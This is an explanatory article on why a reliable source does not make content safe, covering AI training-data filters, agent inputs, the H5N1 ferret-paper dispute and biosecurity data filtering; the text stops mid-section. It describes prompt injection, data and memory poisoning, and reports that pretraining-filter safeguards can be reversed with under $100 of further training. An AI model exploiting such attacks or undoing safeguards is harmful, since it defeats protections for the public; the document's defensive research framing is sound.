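# Trustworthy sources and safe content in AI training and agent systems

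## What "trustworthy" and "safe" mean, and where outside text enters a model

A language model learns from text that other people wrote, and it takes in more whenever someone uses it to read a document or search the web. Developers have to choose what to let in, and they often choose by origin. They admit material from respected or verified sources, and exclude material from unknown ones or give it less weight. Origin is good evidence about some things, such as whether a claim is likely to be true or whether somebody has tampered with a file, but it is poor evidence about whether the content will do harm once a model has learned it, followed it or passed it on.

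An episode from virology shows the difference. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed two draft papers submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. Both described how researchers had mutated H5N1 bird flu until it spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in influenza research. The board's stated concern was misuse rather than error. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that the board first asked for the removal of details that could help someone misuse the work, but in March 2012 backed publication in full.

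Anyone handling such a paper has to decide whether to believe it and what harm it can do. The journal's reputation helps them decide whether to believe it, but is nearly useless for judging harm. Accuracy can even increase the harm, since a dangerous method is more dangerous if it works.

### Four properties behind the word "trusted"

Source reliability is how often what a source says is accurate. In *The SMeL Test*, a benchmark of whether language models can tell good sources from bad, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) rank seven kinds of source from most to least reliable: *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction, and documents with no known author. By "trustworthy" they mean only that a reader can expect a source's factual claims to be consistently accurate, and they add in a footnote that such a source may still be biased or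 selective. Even a reliable source can sometimes publish something inaccurate, so *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how models choose between conflicting facts, separates the credibility of the source from the credibility of the message. Its experiments use equally plausible claims, so that only the source differs.

An item has integrity if nobody has altered it without the right to do so. A system judges this from the item's provenance, the record of where it came from and who handled it. Security engineers also use integrity labels to record how far a system can rely on an item's origin and handling. The simplest kind of label, used in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), has two values, trusted and untrusted. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command shell for AI agents, gives a typical rule for using the label, under which a system permits an action only if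 the model's decision to take it depends only on inputs from trusted sources. Sometimes a system needs to raise an item's integrity label after an explicit check, which is called endorsement.

Authority is a party's right to give a model instructions. OpenAI, for instance, trains its models to put system instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, with text from tools last. A text can be reliable without having authority. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, says that Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool but should treat any instructions in that output as information, not commands.

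Hazard is the harm an item can do when a person or AI system learns it, acts on it or passes it on, whether or not it is true.

Each of the four properties can occur without the others. An encyclopedia's history of a small town, copied onto an unknown website, comes from a source that is usually right, but nobody can show that the copy is faithful, and the text is harmless and has no authority to give commands. A fan-fiction story that comes directly from its author's page, with proof that nobody changed a word, has integrity but none of the other three. A request has only authority if a user who often mixes up dates asks an assistant to book a birthday dinner by writing in a note that the whole office can edit. The user has every right to ask, but the date may be wrong and a colleague may have changed the note. An anonymous chain message that recommends a poisonous home remedy, and that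 people rewrite each time they forward it, has only hazard.

People easily mistake integrity for reliability. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied agents that choose between competing software packages. They found that one publisher's false remark about a rival could change which package an agent chose. A valid signature did little to prevent this, because it proves who published the entry, not that the remark is true.

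There are still sound reasons to sort text by source. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which presents a formal language for writing agent programs, argues that inspecting text for malicious content starts an arms race, because attackers look for a way around each new detector. It favours defences that classify inputs by source instead. This is a strong argument for using source to decide whose instructions a model should obey, but not for using it to judge whether text is dangerous, because a dangerous passage from a trusted source keeps its trusted label.

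### Reliable or not, harmless or not

A source can be reliable or unreliable, and its content can be hazardous or not, which gives four cases. In the table, each case is judged from the standpoint of a person who might act on what they read.

| | Harmless content | Hazardous content |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable source | An encyclopedia entry with the correct budget of a government agency | A medical handbook's correct figure for a fatal overdose of a common painkiller |
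| Unreliable source | A fan-fiction story with an invented budget for the same agency | A forum joke that recommends putting glue on pizza |

Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, gave real users the glue advice soon after their full release, and also recommended eating rocks. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that both answers apparently came from facetious Reddit posts and articles in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Screening by source could have caught these posts and articles, because the danger came from believing something false. But the same screening would discard the harmless story and let the overdose figure through.

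### Where outside text enters

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages and then combine it with search, filters and other software. Outside text enters both during training and after release, and different parties vouch for it at different stages.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet. At that scale, the data curators who vouch for this material have to rely mostly on programs. A quality filter keeps text that resembles a chosen set of good sources. A hazard filter removes text that its designers or a classifier judge harmful, whatever its source. One kind, the toxicity filter, looks for abusive language. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a hazard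 filter for biology that ignores the publisher's reputation and searches each document for terms from a blocklist. Documents with two or more such terms go to a classifier, a small model that judges whether the text really concerns dangerous biology. A stricter version of the filter removes those documents without this second check. Pretraining is also exposed to poisoning, in which an attacker plants items in the training data to change the trained model.

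Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained model with a much smaller set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. The team that assembles the set vouches for it. When another model writes the examples, as is increasingly common, the team relies on that model as well as on its own checks.

Human feedback brings in the judgments of people who rate or compare a model's responses. The developer, or the contractor who recruited the raters, vouches for them. The developer then trains a reward model on the ratings, and the reward model scores another model's answers during training, including answers that no rater has seen.

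Once a model is in use, outside text enters its input through retrieval, which fetches documents, and through other tools, which return text such as search results or program output. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that older retrieval systems mostly drew on small, vetted databases. An assistant that searches the open web may have little more than a search engine's ranking to judge documents by. RAND's *Data Provenance* recommends trust filters and content scoring so that systems use only vetted documents. These measures can keep planted text out, but they would stop the ferret paper only if the content score measured hazard.

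Agents, which are models that pursue a goal over many steps with tools and little supervision, also take in emails, shared files, catalogue entries, messages from other agents and notes from their own memory. The basis for trusting these is usually the channel they arrive through, as shown by an account or a signature. Any of them can carry a prompt injection, which is text placed in outside material to make a model do something its user did not ask for.

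### Hazard depends on the use

The same text can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, so a hazard rating has to specify how the text will be used. Reading a text, training a model on it, acting on it and publishing it each raise different risks.

A biology model can learn from viral protein sequences that mean nothing to most readers. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and those of Evo 2, which models genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that both models did worse on virus-related tasks as a result. When researchers later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting such sequences and at predicting variants of the COVID-19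 virus that escape immunity. So Bloomfield and colleagues propose five tiers for pathogen data, based on what a model could learn to do from each kind, with no exemption for data from a famous laboratory. They present the tiers as hypotheses, and the scheme would need revision if models could learn the dangerous skills from the lower tiers alone.

A model can still use hazardous information that was filtered out of its pretraining data if it retrieves that information later. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. The models lacked this knowledge and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training intended to restore it, but they could still use the information when a search tool placed it in their input.

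A model may act even when it rates a notice as not credible. *Beyond Belief* (2026) had models rate a notice's credibility, then gave them a user's request and simulated tools for carrying it out. Across four models, higher ratings went with more execution, but low ratings did not reliably prevent it, so a system that records only whether a model rates a notice as credible would miss some of the harm. The rating step still offered some protection, as harmful execution rose by 15 percentage points on average without it.

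For publishing, the audience matters as much as the content. Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the five tiers, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to sensitive biological data, but that nobody should post it where downloads can't be traced. Similarly, a nurse may need the overdose figure in the table, but it could harm a person at risk of suicide.

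### Evidence scattered by stage

No work appears to trace the confusion of source with hazard from pretraining through to agents. Researchers have mostly studied it one stage at a time and under different names. *LAAF* (2026), a survey of accountability for language models, covers the whole life cycle, but it groups harms by the stage where they begin to establish who should answer for them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a related error called "safety attribute laundering", in which an agent rewrites a text, loses the record of its origin, and then gives the result a stronger role than that origin warrants. That error involves a wrong source label, but even a correct one can mislead anyone who reads it as a statement about harm.

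Some systems check both source and content. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a defence for agents that work inside a web browser, checks a tool's origin and its behaviour separately, then merges the results into a green, yellow or red label. A red label alone does not show whether the problem is the tool's origin or its behaviour.

A false statement that enters an agent's memory once can return in every later session that touches on it. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) treats whether content is dangerous and how much to trust it as separate questions, and tests a defence for each on a memory system that Karunanidhi's own company builds. A screen that examined content refused none of 360 planted falsehoods, because they contained no instructions and read like ordinary conversation. Ranking memories by source restored much of the lost accuracy when source was given enough weight. But when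 the correct answers had come through untrusted channels, the same ranking buried all of them, and accuracy fell to about 4%.

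## Why a reliable source can supply harmful content

People rarely spell out the argument from a good source to a safe item. Written out, it runs:

1. This source is reliable.
2. This item comes from this source.
3. Therefore this item is harmless.

The premises are about accuracy, so a conclusion about harm doesn't follow from them. The argument needs another premise, usually unstated, that whatever comes from a reliable source is harmless.

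That hidden premise combines two claims, that a reliable source's items are accurate and that accurate items are harmless. The first is only roughly true. Goel, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, describe how misinformation researchers rate whole outlets and then apply the rating to every story, even though reliable and unreliable outlets both publish some true stories and some false ones. But a reliable source publishes few false stories by definition, so the larger problem is the claim that accurate items are harmless.

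One dangerous document from a reliable source refutes the hidden premise that everything from such a source is safe. Most people would more likely claim that items from reliable sources are hazardous less often than others, or so rarely that nobody needs to check. Such claims about rates can hold in one collection of documents and fail in another, depending on how the harm comes about.

### True and dangerous

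In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He leaves out false information because many of the ways it harms people are obvious.

Some of his categories depend on how information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general approach, which may be all a capable developer needs. Sometimes just learning that something can be done is enough. An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public, because someone looking for a way to do harm has a huge number of options to search, and pointing out the most promising ones shortens the search.

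A good reputation can make each of these worse. Specifics are more useful when they are correct. A respected laboratory's demonstration convinces people that something is possible, while an anonymous boast would not, and a famous journal draws more attention than an obscure one. Bostrom catalogues such harms but does not estimate how common or serious they are. His paper therefore refutes the strict premise but leaves the claim about rates open.

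He also notes that information is sometimes dangerous because it is partial, and that the remedy may then be to provide more. Goel and colleagues give the example of a November 2022 *Washington Post* headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". This was true, so a fact-checker who tested only its truth would have passed it. But most Americans had been vaccinated by then, so they could account for most of the deaths even if each of them ran a much lower risk. Without that context, the headline was useful to anyone arguing that the vaccine didn't work. The newspaper later changed it.

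### The bird-flu papers

The dispute over the two H5N1 papers is a good test of the assumption that reliable sources supply safe content, because the sources were so respectable. The US National Institutes of Health funded the work. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center submitted one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted the other to *Nature*. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the journals' editors gave both papers special review because they recognised that someone could use the results to make a weapon.

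The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements. On 20 December 2011, the National Institutes of Health announced that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) had advised publishing the general conclusions of the H5N1 research but leaving out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. The advice was not binding. In an article that January, the board's members explained that they had been unanimous and that they considered the potential harm to the public unusually great. They wanted the details withheld even though they called the research well intended and said that it might help the world prepare for a pandemic.

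Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board also feared publication would draw more laboratories into the work, making an accidental release more likely.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 participants together in Geneva. They preferred full disclosure on public-health grounds and agreed that redaction was not a workable option for these papers. No practical system existed for passing the redacted details to the scientists who needed them, and some participants thought experts could work them out anyway.

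The board met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts, clarifications from the researchers and some unpublished data. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board also voted 12 to 6 to recommend releasing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision. The majority now judged that neither paper would enable misuse in the near term and that both might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse immediately and that its benefits were unlikely to arrive soon. Ken Berns, a board member, gave a more practical reason for the reversal in *One Study, Two Paths*. He wrote that nobody had found a way to make redaction work and no agency was willing to take it on.

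*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in full in early May, as Devitt reported in *After epic debate, avian flu research sees light of day* (2012). Fouchier's appeared in *Science* on 22 June, according to Science News' *Second of two blocked flu papers released*.

The board's view of the danger changed between December and March while the laboratories and journals stayed the same, so nobody could have inferred either assessment from the source. The board concluded that releasing the papers still raised concerns about misuse, but the majority recommended publication because they thought the benefits justified the risk. It remains uncertain how dangerous the papers were, since 18 experts read the same text and disagreed.

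The US government had released a new oversight policy on 29 March, the day before the board recommended publication. As Epstein describes it, the policy called for special scrutiny of federally funded research that used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could reasonably be expected to produce any of seven listed effects, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit. These criteria depend on what an experiment would do, regardless of the laboratory's reputation.

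### Sources vetted for something else

A journal's reputation rests mainly on peer review, in which other scientists judge whether a study is sound and worth publishing. Reviewers may notice a danger, but journals and reviewers hardly ever reject papers on biosafety or biosecurity grounds, according to *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation*. This is partly because of a 1985 US directive, under which the government either classifies fundamental research or leaves researchers free to publish it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that this leaves little room for redaction, and that editors have almost always published worrying virus papers in full. They usually asked for more detail about safety precautions and often added an editorial on the value of the work.

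Preprint servers post scientists' papers before peer review, but some still screen them for harm. *The Story behind the Science*, a history of bioRxiv and medRxiv, reports that both servers put a "not peer-reviewed" notice on every paper but decline papers that might undermine public-health measures. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the people who ran them worried that weak papers would set off runs on common medicines, so they excluded all treatment predictions based only on computer modelling. This screening addressed one kind of harm and would not necessarily catch a paper that could help someone build a weapon. But a developer who ranks journals above preprint servers is ranking them by quality checks, and may be preferring the source that screens less for harm.

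### Other people's text under a trusted name

A reliable publisher also carries text that it didn't write, such as readers' comments, advertisements and quotations. Its reputation is only a limited guide to such text. An archive that copies a propaganda leaflet word for word is a reliable source for what the leaflet said, but the copy is as inflammatory as the original.

Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) describes people who place pages on an established website because the site already ranks well in search results. The site earned that ranking mainly with its own material, but the guest pages benefit from it too. Google found cases that involved licensing deals, partial ownership and other ties between the host and the outside party, and concluded that no such tie makes the pages the host's own content. The policy allows outside contributions, such as freelance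 articles and users' posts, unless someone publishes them to exploit the site's ranking. Separately, Google tries to detect sections that differ starkly from the rest of a site, and ranks them as if they were standalone sites.

Google is concerned with search quality, but anyone who rates sources can use its remedy and rate a newspaper's reporting separately from the coupon pages it hosts. Separate ratings assess the source correctly, but they don't show whether a given page is harmful.

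The policy also shows that a good reputation attracts people who want to exploit it. Someone who wants to plant a few documents in training data has the same reason to prefer a respected dataset to an obscure one.

People can misuse a source's reputation without adding anything to the source. Goel and colleagues studied news links shared between May 2018 and November 2021 by a panel of more than 1.6 million US Twitter users. They compared mainstream articles that the same people tended to share alongside stories from fake-news sites with other articles from the same outlets. A program searched both groups for short statements of who does what to whom, such as "vaccines harm people", that also appeared in misinformation. It found an average of 0.94 per article in the first group and 0.58 in the second. The researchers treat the lower figure as background noise from language that news reports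 ordinarily share. The difference remained after they adjusted for the political leanings of each article's audience.

These figures show an association but can't establish motives, though some people made theirs explicit in their tweets. In 2020, people who had spread false stories about voter fraud recirculated a 2012 *New York Times* article on faulty postal ballots, and one of them stressed that even the *Times* agreed with them. Nobody had altered the article, and the newspaper's reputation helped make it useful to them.

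A reputable outlet also reaches more people. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) reports research by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, who used surveys and AI to estimate how more than 13,000 Facebook posts affected people's willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced willingness more per view, but few people saw them. Unflagged posts that encouraged doubt about the vaccine, many of them factually accurate, had 46 times the total effect. One of the most viewed was a true story in a reputable newspaper about a doctor who died shortly after his vaccination. The researchers roughly estimate that three million more people might have been vaccinated if they had not seen such posts.

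### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer has 10,000 documents and somebody has correctly judged each one for accuracy and for hazard.

| | Harmless | Hazardous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 7,920 | 80 | 8,000 |
| Inaccurate | 1,880 | 120 | 2,000 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

In this collection, 200 of the 10,000 documents are hazardous, so P(hazardous) is 2%. Inaccurate documents are six times as likely to be hazardous as accurate ones (6% versus 1%).

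Now suppose that 6,000 of the documents come from reliable sources, which are accurate 95% of the time, and that a document's hazard depends only on whether it is accurate. Then

P(hazardous given reliable source) = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 6% = 1.25%.

A document from this source is therefore less likely to be hazardous (1.25% rather than 2%), but 75 of its 6,000 documents still are. A more accurate source would not help much, because even one that never made a mistake would have a hazard rate of 1%, the rate among accurate documents.

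A perfect accuracy filter would do slightly worse in absolute terms. It would remove all 2,000 inaccurate documents, including 120 hazardous ones, but leave 80 accurate hazardous documents, or 40% of the original hazardous total.

Hazardous documents are so rare that calling every document harmless, whatever its source, is right 98% of the time. Limiting the claim to documents from reliable sources raises its accuracy only to 98.75%, so that figure is not strong support for inferring that a document is harmless because its source is reliable.

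The advantage can also reverse. Suppose that in a collection of technical manuals, 3% of accurate documents and 1% of inaccurate ones are hazardous, because a method that works is more dangerous than one that fails. With the same mix of sources and the same 8,000 accurate documents, 260 documents, or 2.6%, are hazardous. Among documents from reliable sources the rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 1% = 2.9%, so these documents are slightly more likely than average to be hazardous. A perfect accuracy filter would remove only 20 of the 260 hazardous documents and raise the hazard rate among the remaining documents to 3%.

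Real rates for the most serious hazards are probably far lower. In *BioTIER*, a set of questions that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) write that only a tiny fraction of tens of millions of biomedical articles could contribute to a catastrophe. If the fraction were one in 100,000 (another invented figure), ten million articles would still include 100 such articles.

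### When the source is a good enough guide

The most obvious advantage of judging by source is that it takes less work than reviewing content. Researchers and companies publish lists of rated web domains, which a program can apply to any set of links. By contrast, a board with 18 voting members spent two days on the second review of the two bird-flu papers, heard presentations by the researchers and a classified briefing, and still split on one of the papers. An automated hazard filter takes far less work than a panel, but it has to process every document.

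A system can also check a source before it opens the content. If it doesn't fetch a page from an unknown site, nothing on that page can influence it. A content check requires a program to read the text, and if that program is a language model, the text may contain instructions meant to mislead it.

A source is also hard to fake when a system verifies provenance. A writer can reword a dangerous passage until a content filter misses it, but can't easily forge another publisher's digital signature. Verification protects against impostors, but not against guest pages that the publisher has agreed to host.

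In some fields, reliable sources are safer. Where harm comes mainly from believing something false, as with much health advice for the general public, a source that makes fewer errors will do less damage per item. Allen, Watts and Rand's finding that the flagged posts were more persuasive per view supports this. The next section covers measurements of how quality and toxicity are related in web text more generally.

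Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. The NSABB likewise starts from a strong preference for open communication. Marshall and colleagues warn that models which refuse broad categories of biology can hinder legitimate research. These are good reasons to admit a document despite its hazard, but not to record it as harmless, because someone who later uses it for another purpose may need to weigh the danger again.

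Whether a developer can rely on source alone comes down to a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the share of hazardous items among those from reliable sources, *h* the average harm that one such item does in the intended use, *d* the share of hazardous items that a content check would catch, and *c* the cost of checking one item, including the value of harmless items that the check wrongly removes. Skipping the content check is justified when

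*d* × *p* × *h* < *c*.

If the rate is the first table's 1.25%, and a check catches 80% of hazardous items and costs one cent per item, the condition holds only when the average hazardous item does less than a dollar's worth of harm. Mildly misleading celebrity news might fall below that limit, but anything that could help someone start an epidemic does not.

The developer also has to know *p* for the particular field and use, and has to keep measuring it, because people who learn which sources go unchecked have a reason to publish there. The obvious way to measure it is to read a random sample, but this works poorly for rare but serious hazards. If a developer reads 1,000 documents from reliable sources and finds nothing hazardous, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That would be up to 30,000 hazardous documents in a collection of ten million. A clean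 sample can therefore justify trusting the source where the possible harms are small, but if a single document could do enormous harm, a person or an automated system has to check the content even if the source is reliable.

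## Pretraining filters that select for quality

Developers usually filter pretraining data for quality first, then remove duplicates, then filter for toxicity, according to *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). The quality step can remove far more than the toxicity step. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reports tests of both kinds of filter on samples of English web text. Two quality filters removed between 11% and 45% of the mentions of named people, depending on the filter and the group of people, while three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1%.

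### How a quality filter works

A classifier-based quality filter takes four steps:

1. The developer chooses reference texts that stand for good writing. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that popular Reddit posts linked to. For LLaMA, Meta used pages that Wikipedia cites as references.
2. A small classifier learns to tell the reference texts from other web pages.
3. The classifier scores every page in the collection by how much it resembles the reference texts.
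4. The developer sets a threshold, and the program keeps the pages that pass it.

In symbols, the score of a page *x* is

*s*(*x*) = P(reference text given the words of *x*),

and the program keeps *x* if *s*(*x*) is above a threshold *t*. During training the classifier sees only the words of each page and a label for the group it came from. No label records whether a page could hurt anyone, so the score can reflect hazard only by accident, when harmful pages happen to read unlike the reference texts. Spam full of slurs may well fail. A clear, well-edited explanation of how to make a poison may well pass.

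The score doesn't measure reliability either, because the classifier doesn't check facts. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) cites research which found that the ratings from GPT-3's filter did not correspond to factual accuracy. A developer who treats a high score as a sign of safety therefore makes two unsupported assumptions, that a page resembling a reliable source is reliable and that a reliable page is harmless.

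Many recent pipelines filter for educational value instead. A large language model rates a sample of pages from 0 to 5, and a much smaller classifier learns to predict its ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three such classifiers. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation and keep the information. All three classifiers gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. At a common threshold of 3, between 5% and 7% of pages passed only because of the rewrite. If the rewriting model followed its instructions, the change in scores came from style, and the pages were about as hazardous as before.

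*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that one of these classifiers gave higher scores to junk that people had planted to spoil training data than to ordinary web text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) cites earlier work that found harmful examples in datasets selected for educational value.

Even so, people often count quality filters as a safety measure. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the methods for keeping out harmful content into eight categories. Two of these are choosing authoritative sources, as Google did when it trained BERT on Wikipedia and books, and filtering for quality. They also quote Google's report on its Gemma models, which describes filters that remove "harmful or low-quality content" without separating the two.

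### The 2023 experiments

Longpre and colleagues tested how quality and toxicity filters affect a model. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, small by today's standards, and varied one feature of the training data at a time. The data came from C4, a large collection of web text, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources. Their quality filter, which Google had used for its PaLM model, used Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as reference texts. For toxicity, they used Perspective, a service that scores text for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity.

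Highly toxic documents scored higher on quality than less toxic ones, and pages that the quality filter rated high or low differed little in profanity or sexual content. Books partly explain this. They had the second-highest quality scores, after Wikipedia, but were also the most toxic domain, since a well-edited novel can contain a lot of swearing and sex. Wikipedia had three times the Pile's average quality score and half its average profanity. The filter's reference texts included both books and Wikipedia, so they varied widely in toxicity.

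Medical papers, other academic papers and code got low quality scores, apparently because they read so little like Wikipedia or a novel. Such a filter may therefore discard some dangerous science by accident, along with much useful science. Filters for educational value probably don't provide this protection, since science pages were among the highest scorers in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's findings.

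Quality filtering raised average question-answering scores by between 0.7% and 2.5%, depending on the threshold, even though the strictest setting discarded more than half of the data. But the filtered models also produced more toxic text. Removing the highest-scoring pages instead also increased toxic text, so the increase can't simply be a side effect of training on better writing. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score can't explain the result.

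The pattern was clearer when whole sources were removed, and two respected sources had opposite effects. Removing books, which made up 7% of the Pile, reduced toxic output by about 6% relative to a model trained on everything, while removing Wikipedia, only 2% of the data, increased it by about 4%.

The toxicity filter reduced toxic output, but models trained on heavily filtered data were worse at recognising toxic text, which matters if they will be used to moderate comments. Models trained with the reverse filter, which removed the least toxic pages, recognised toxic text best. Question-answering performance also fell, by 2.7% on average at the strictest setting, but that setting removed 39% of the data, so some of the loss may come from the smaller dataset.

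Because of the cost, Longpre and colleagues didn't repeat their training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also used Perspective both to filter the data and to grade most of the models' output. A paper on how a virus spreads can be politely worded, so neither of their filters would have screened for the kind of hazard in the bird-flu papers.

### A filter for dangerous biology

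The filter in *Deep Ignorance* looks for hazardous content. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model draw up a blocklist from 24,453 documents on topics close to biological weapons. A simple word search using the blocklist lets through 91.58% of the pretraining collection. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents can then check the rest. The whole filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

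The strong version, which uses the blocklist alone, removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final phase of training. The weak version filters pretraining documents the same way, but in the final phase it uses the classifier, which cleared nearly half of the flagged documents and reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

To see whether the models still learned dangerous biology, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but less harmful facts. When models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did about as well as chance. Their general knowledge stayed about the same. They withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), while the usual safeguards that developers add after pretraining withstand a few hundred steps at most.

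According to an appendix, the vast majority of documents flagged for removal in the final training phase came from a collection of academic papers and a general web collection. The flagged papers were commonly about biomedicine, public health and virology. Scientific papers were also a common source of the web text that seemed correctly flagged. Source reliability ratings would normally place such papers near the top, so a filter based on those ratings would have kept much of what this one removed.

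The filter was trained mostly on scientific text, so it was likely to flag scientific text, and the share of papers it flagged is not a measure of how many are dangerous. The researchers read only a small random sample of what it removed and found many false alarms, including a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying.

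The filter can't stop a model from using hazardous text that it reads later. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful topics, did prevent this when the researchers supplied abstracts of biology papers along with questions about them. But no combination of defences worked when the attacker both trained the model further and supplied the text. The researchers point out that a company that keeps control of its model could benefit from this weakness by storing hazardous documents in a database that the model can search only for trusted users.

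### The price of undoing it

A safeguard that withstands ten thousand training steps can still be inexpensive to remove. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Data is much easier to obtain for protein models, because public databases hold the sequences that a developer leaves out.

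Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and filtered viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. The filter had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, scores for predicting which mutations matter in viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and 0.071 for filtered ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Filtered and unfiltered models improved equally on other proteins.

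Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly got worse, so a developer who removed viral proteins mainly out of concern about pandemic flu would have gained little. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance and cost only about $80 in computing, even for the largest model.

### Lost science and disputed definitions

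The most common objection to hazard filters is that they remove useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on unrelated subjects, but their tests of harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics because these overlapped too much with the material they wanted to remove. Honest researchers in those fields have the most to lose from filtering. If only a tiny fraction of biology needs restricting, as Marshall and colleagues argue, a blocklist that removes one document in twelve is also too broad.

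The BioTIER benchmark divides biological content into three sets. The narrowest, Catastrophe Avoidance, covers content such as protocols for obtaining live high-risk pathogens. Under the proposal, developers would exclude this content from training data, and models would refuse questions about it from general users. The middle set covers research with notable potential for misuse, such as general methods for engineering viruses, and would be open to verified scientists. The widest, Related Biology, covers harmless topics and basic questions about risky ones, which models would always answer. Fifteen experts wrote 542 test questions across the three sets.

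Hazard is harder to define than these sets suggest, and Marshall and colleagues themselves describe the line between dangerous and useful knowledge as a gradient. They put passaging (growing a virus through a series of hosts or cell cultures) in the middle set, and assessing the pandemic potential of engineered organisms in the narrowest. The ferret experiments involved some of both. WMDP-Bio includes a question about mutations in airborne H5N1, so by that standard the filter should hide findings that an expert board voted to publish. BioTIER also sorts questions rather than documents, so a developer would still have to work out which papers answer them.

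Whatever the definition, automated classifiers often misapply it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which trains models on text with safety scores, reports an audit of 975 documents that its classifier had rated as severely harmful. Only 2.7% were severely harmful, and 61% were harmless, including source code and chemical safety data sheets. The classifier seldom made the opposite mistake within the flagged set, as only 3 of 1,000 documents with the next two lower scores were severely harmful. Over-flagging is acceptable in a two-stage filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where a more accurate check follows a first check that uses little compute.

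False alarms affect some groups more than others. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, filtering with a widely used list of offensive words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men.

### Whether some toxic text helps

There is also evidence that removing harmful text can make a model harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of 4chan text, which made up 0% to 25% of the data.

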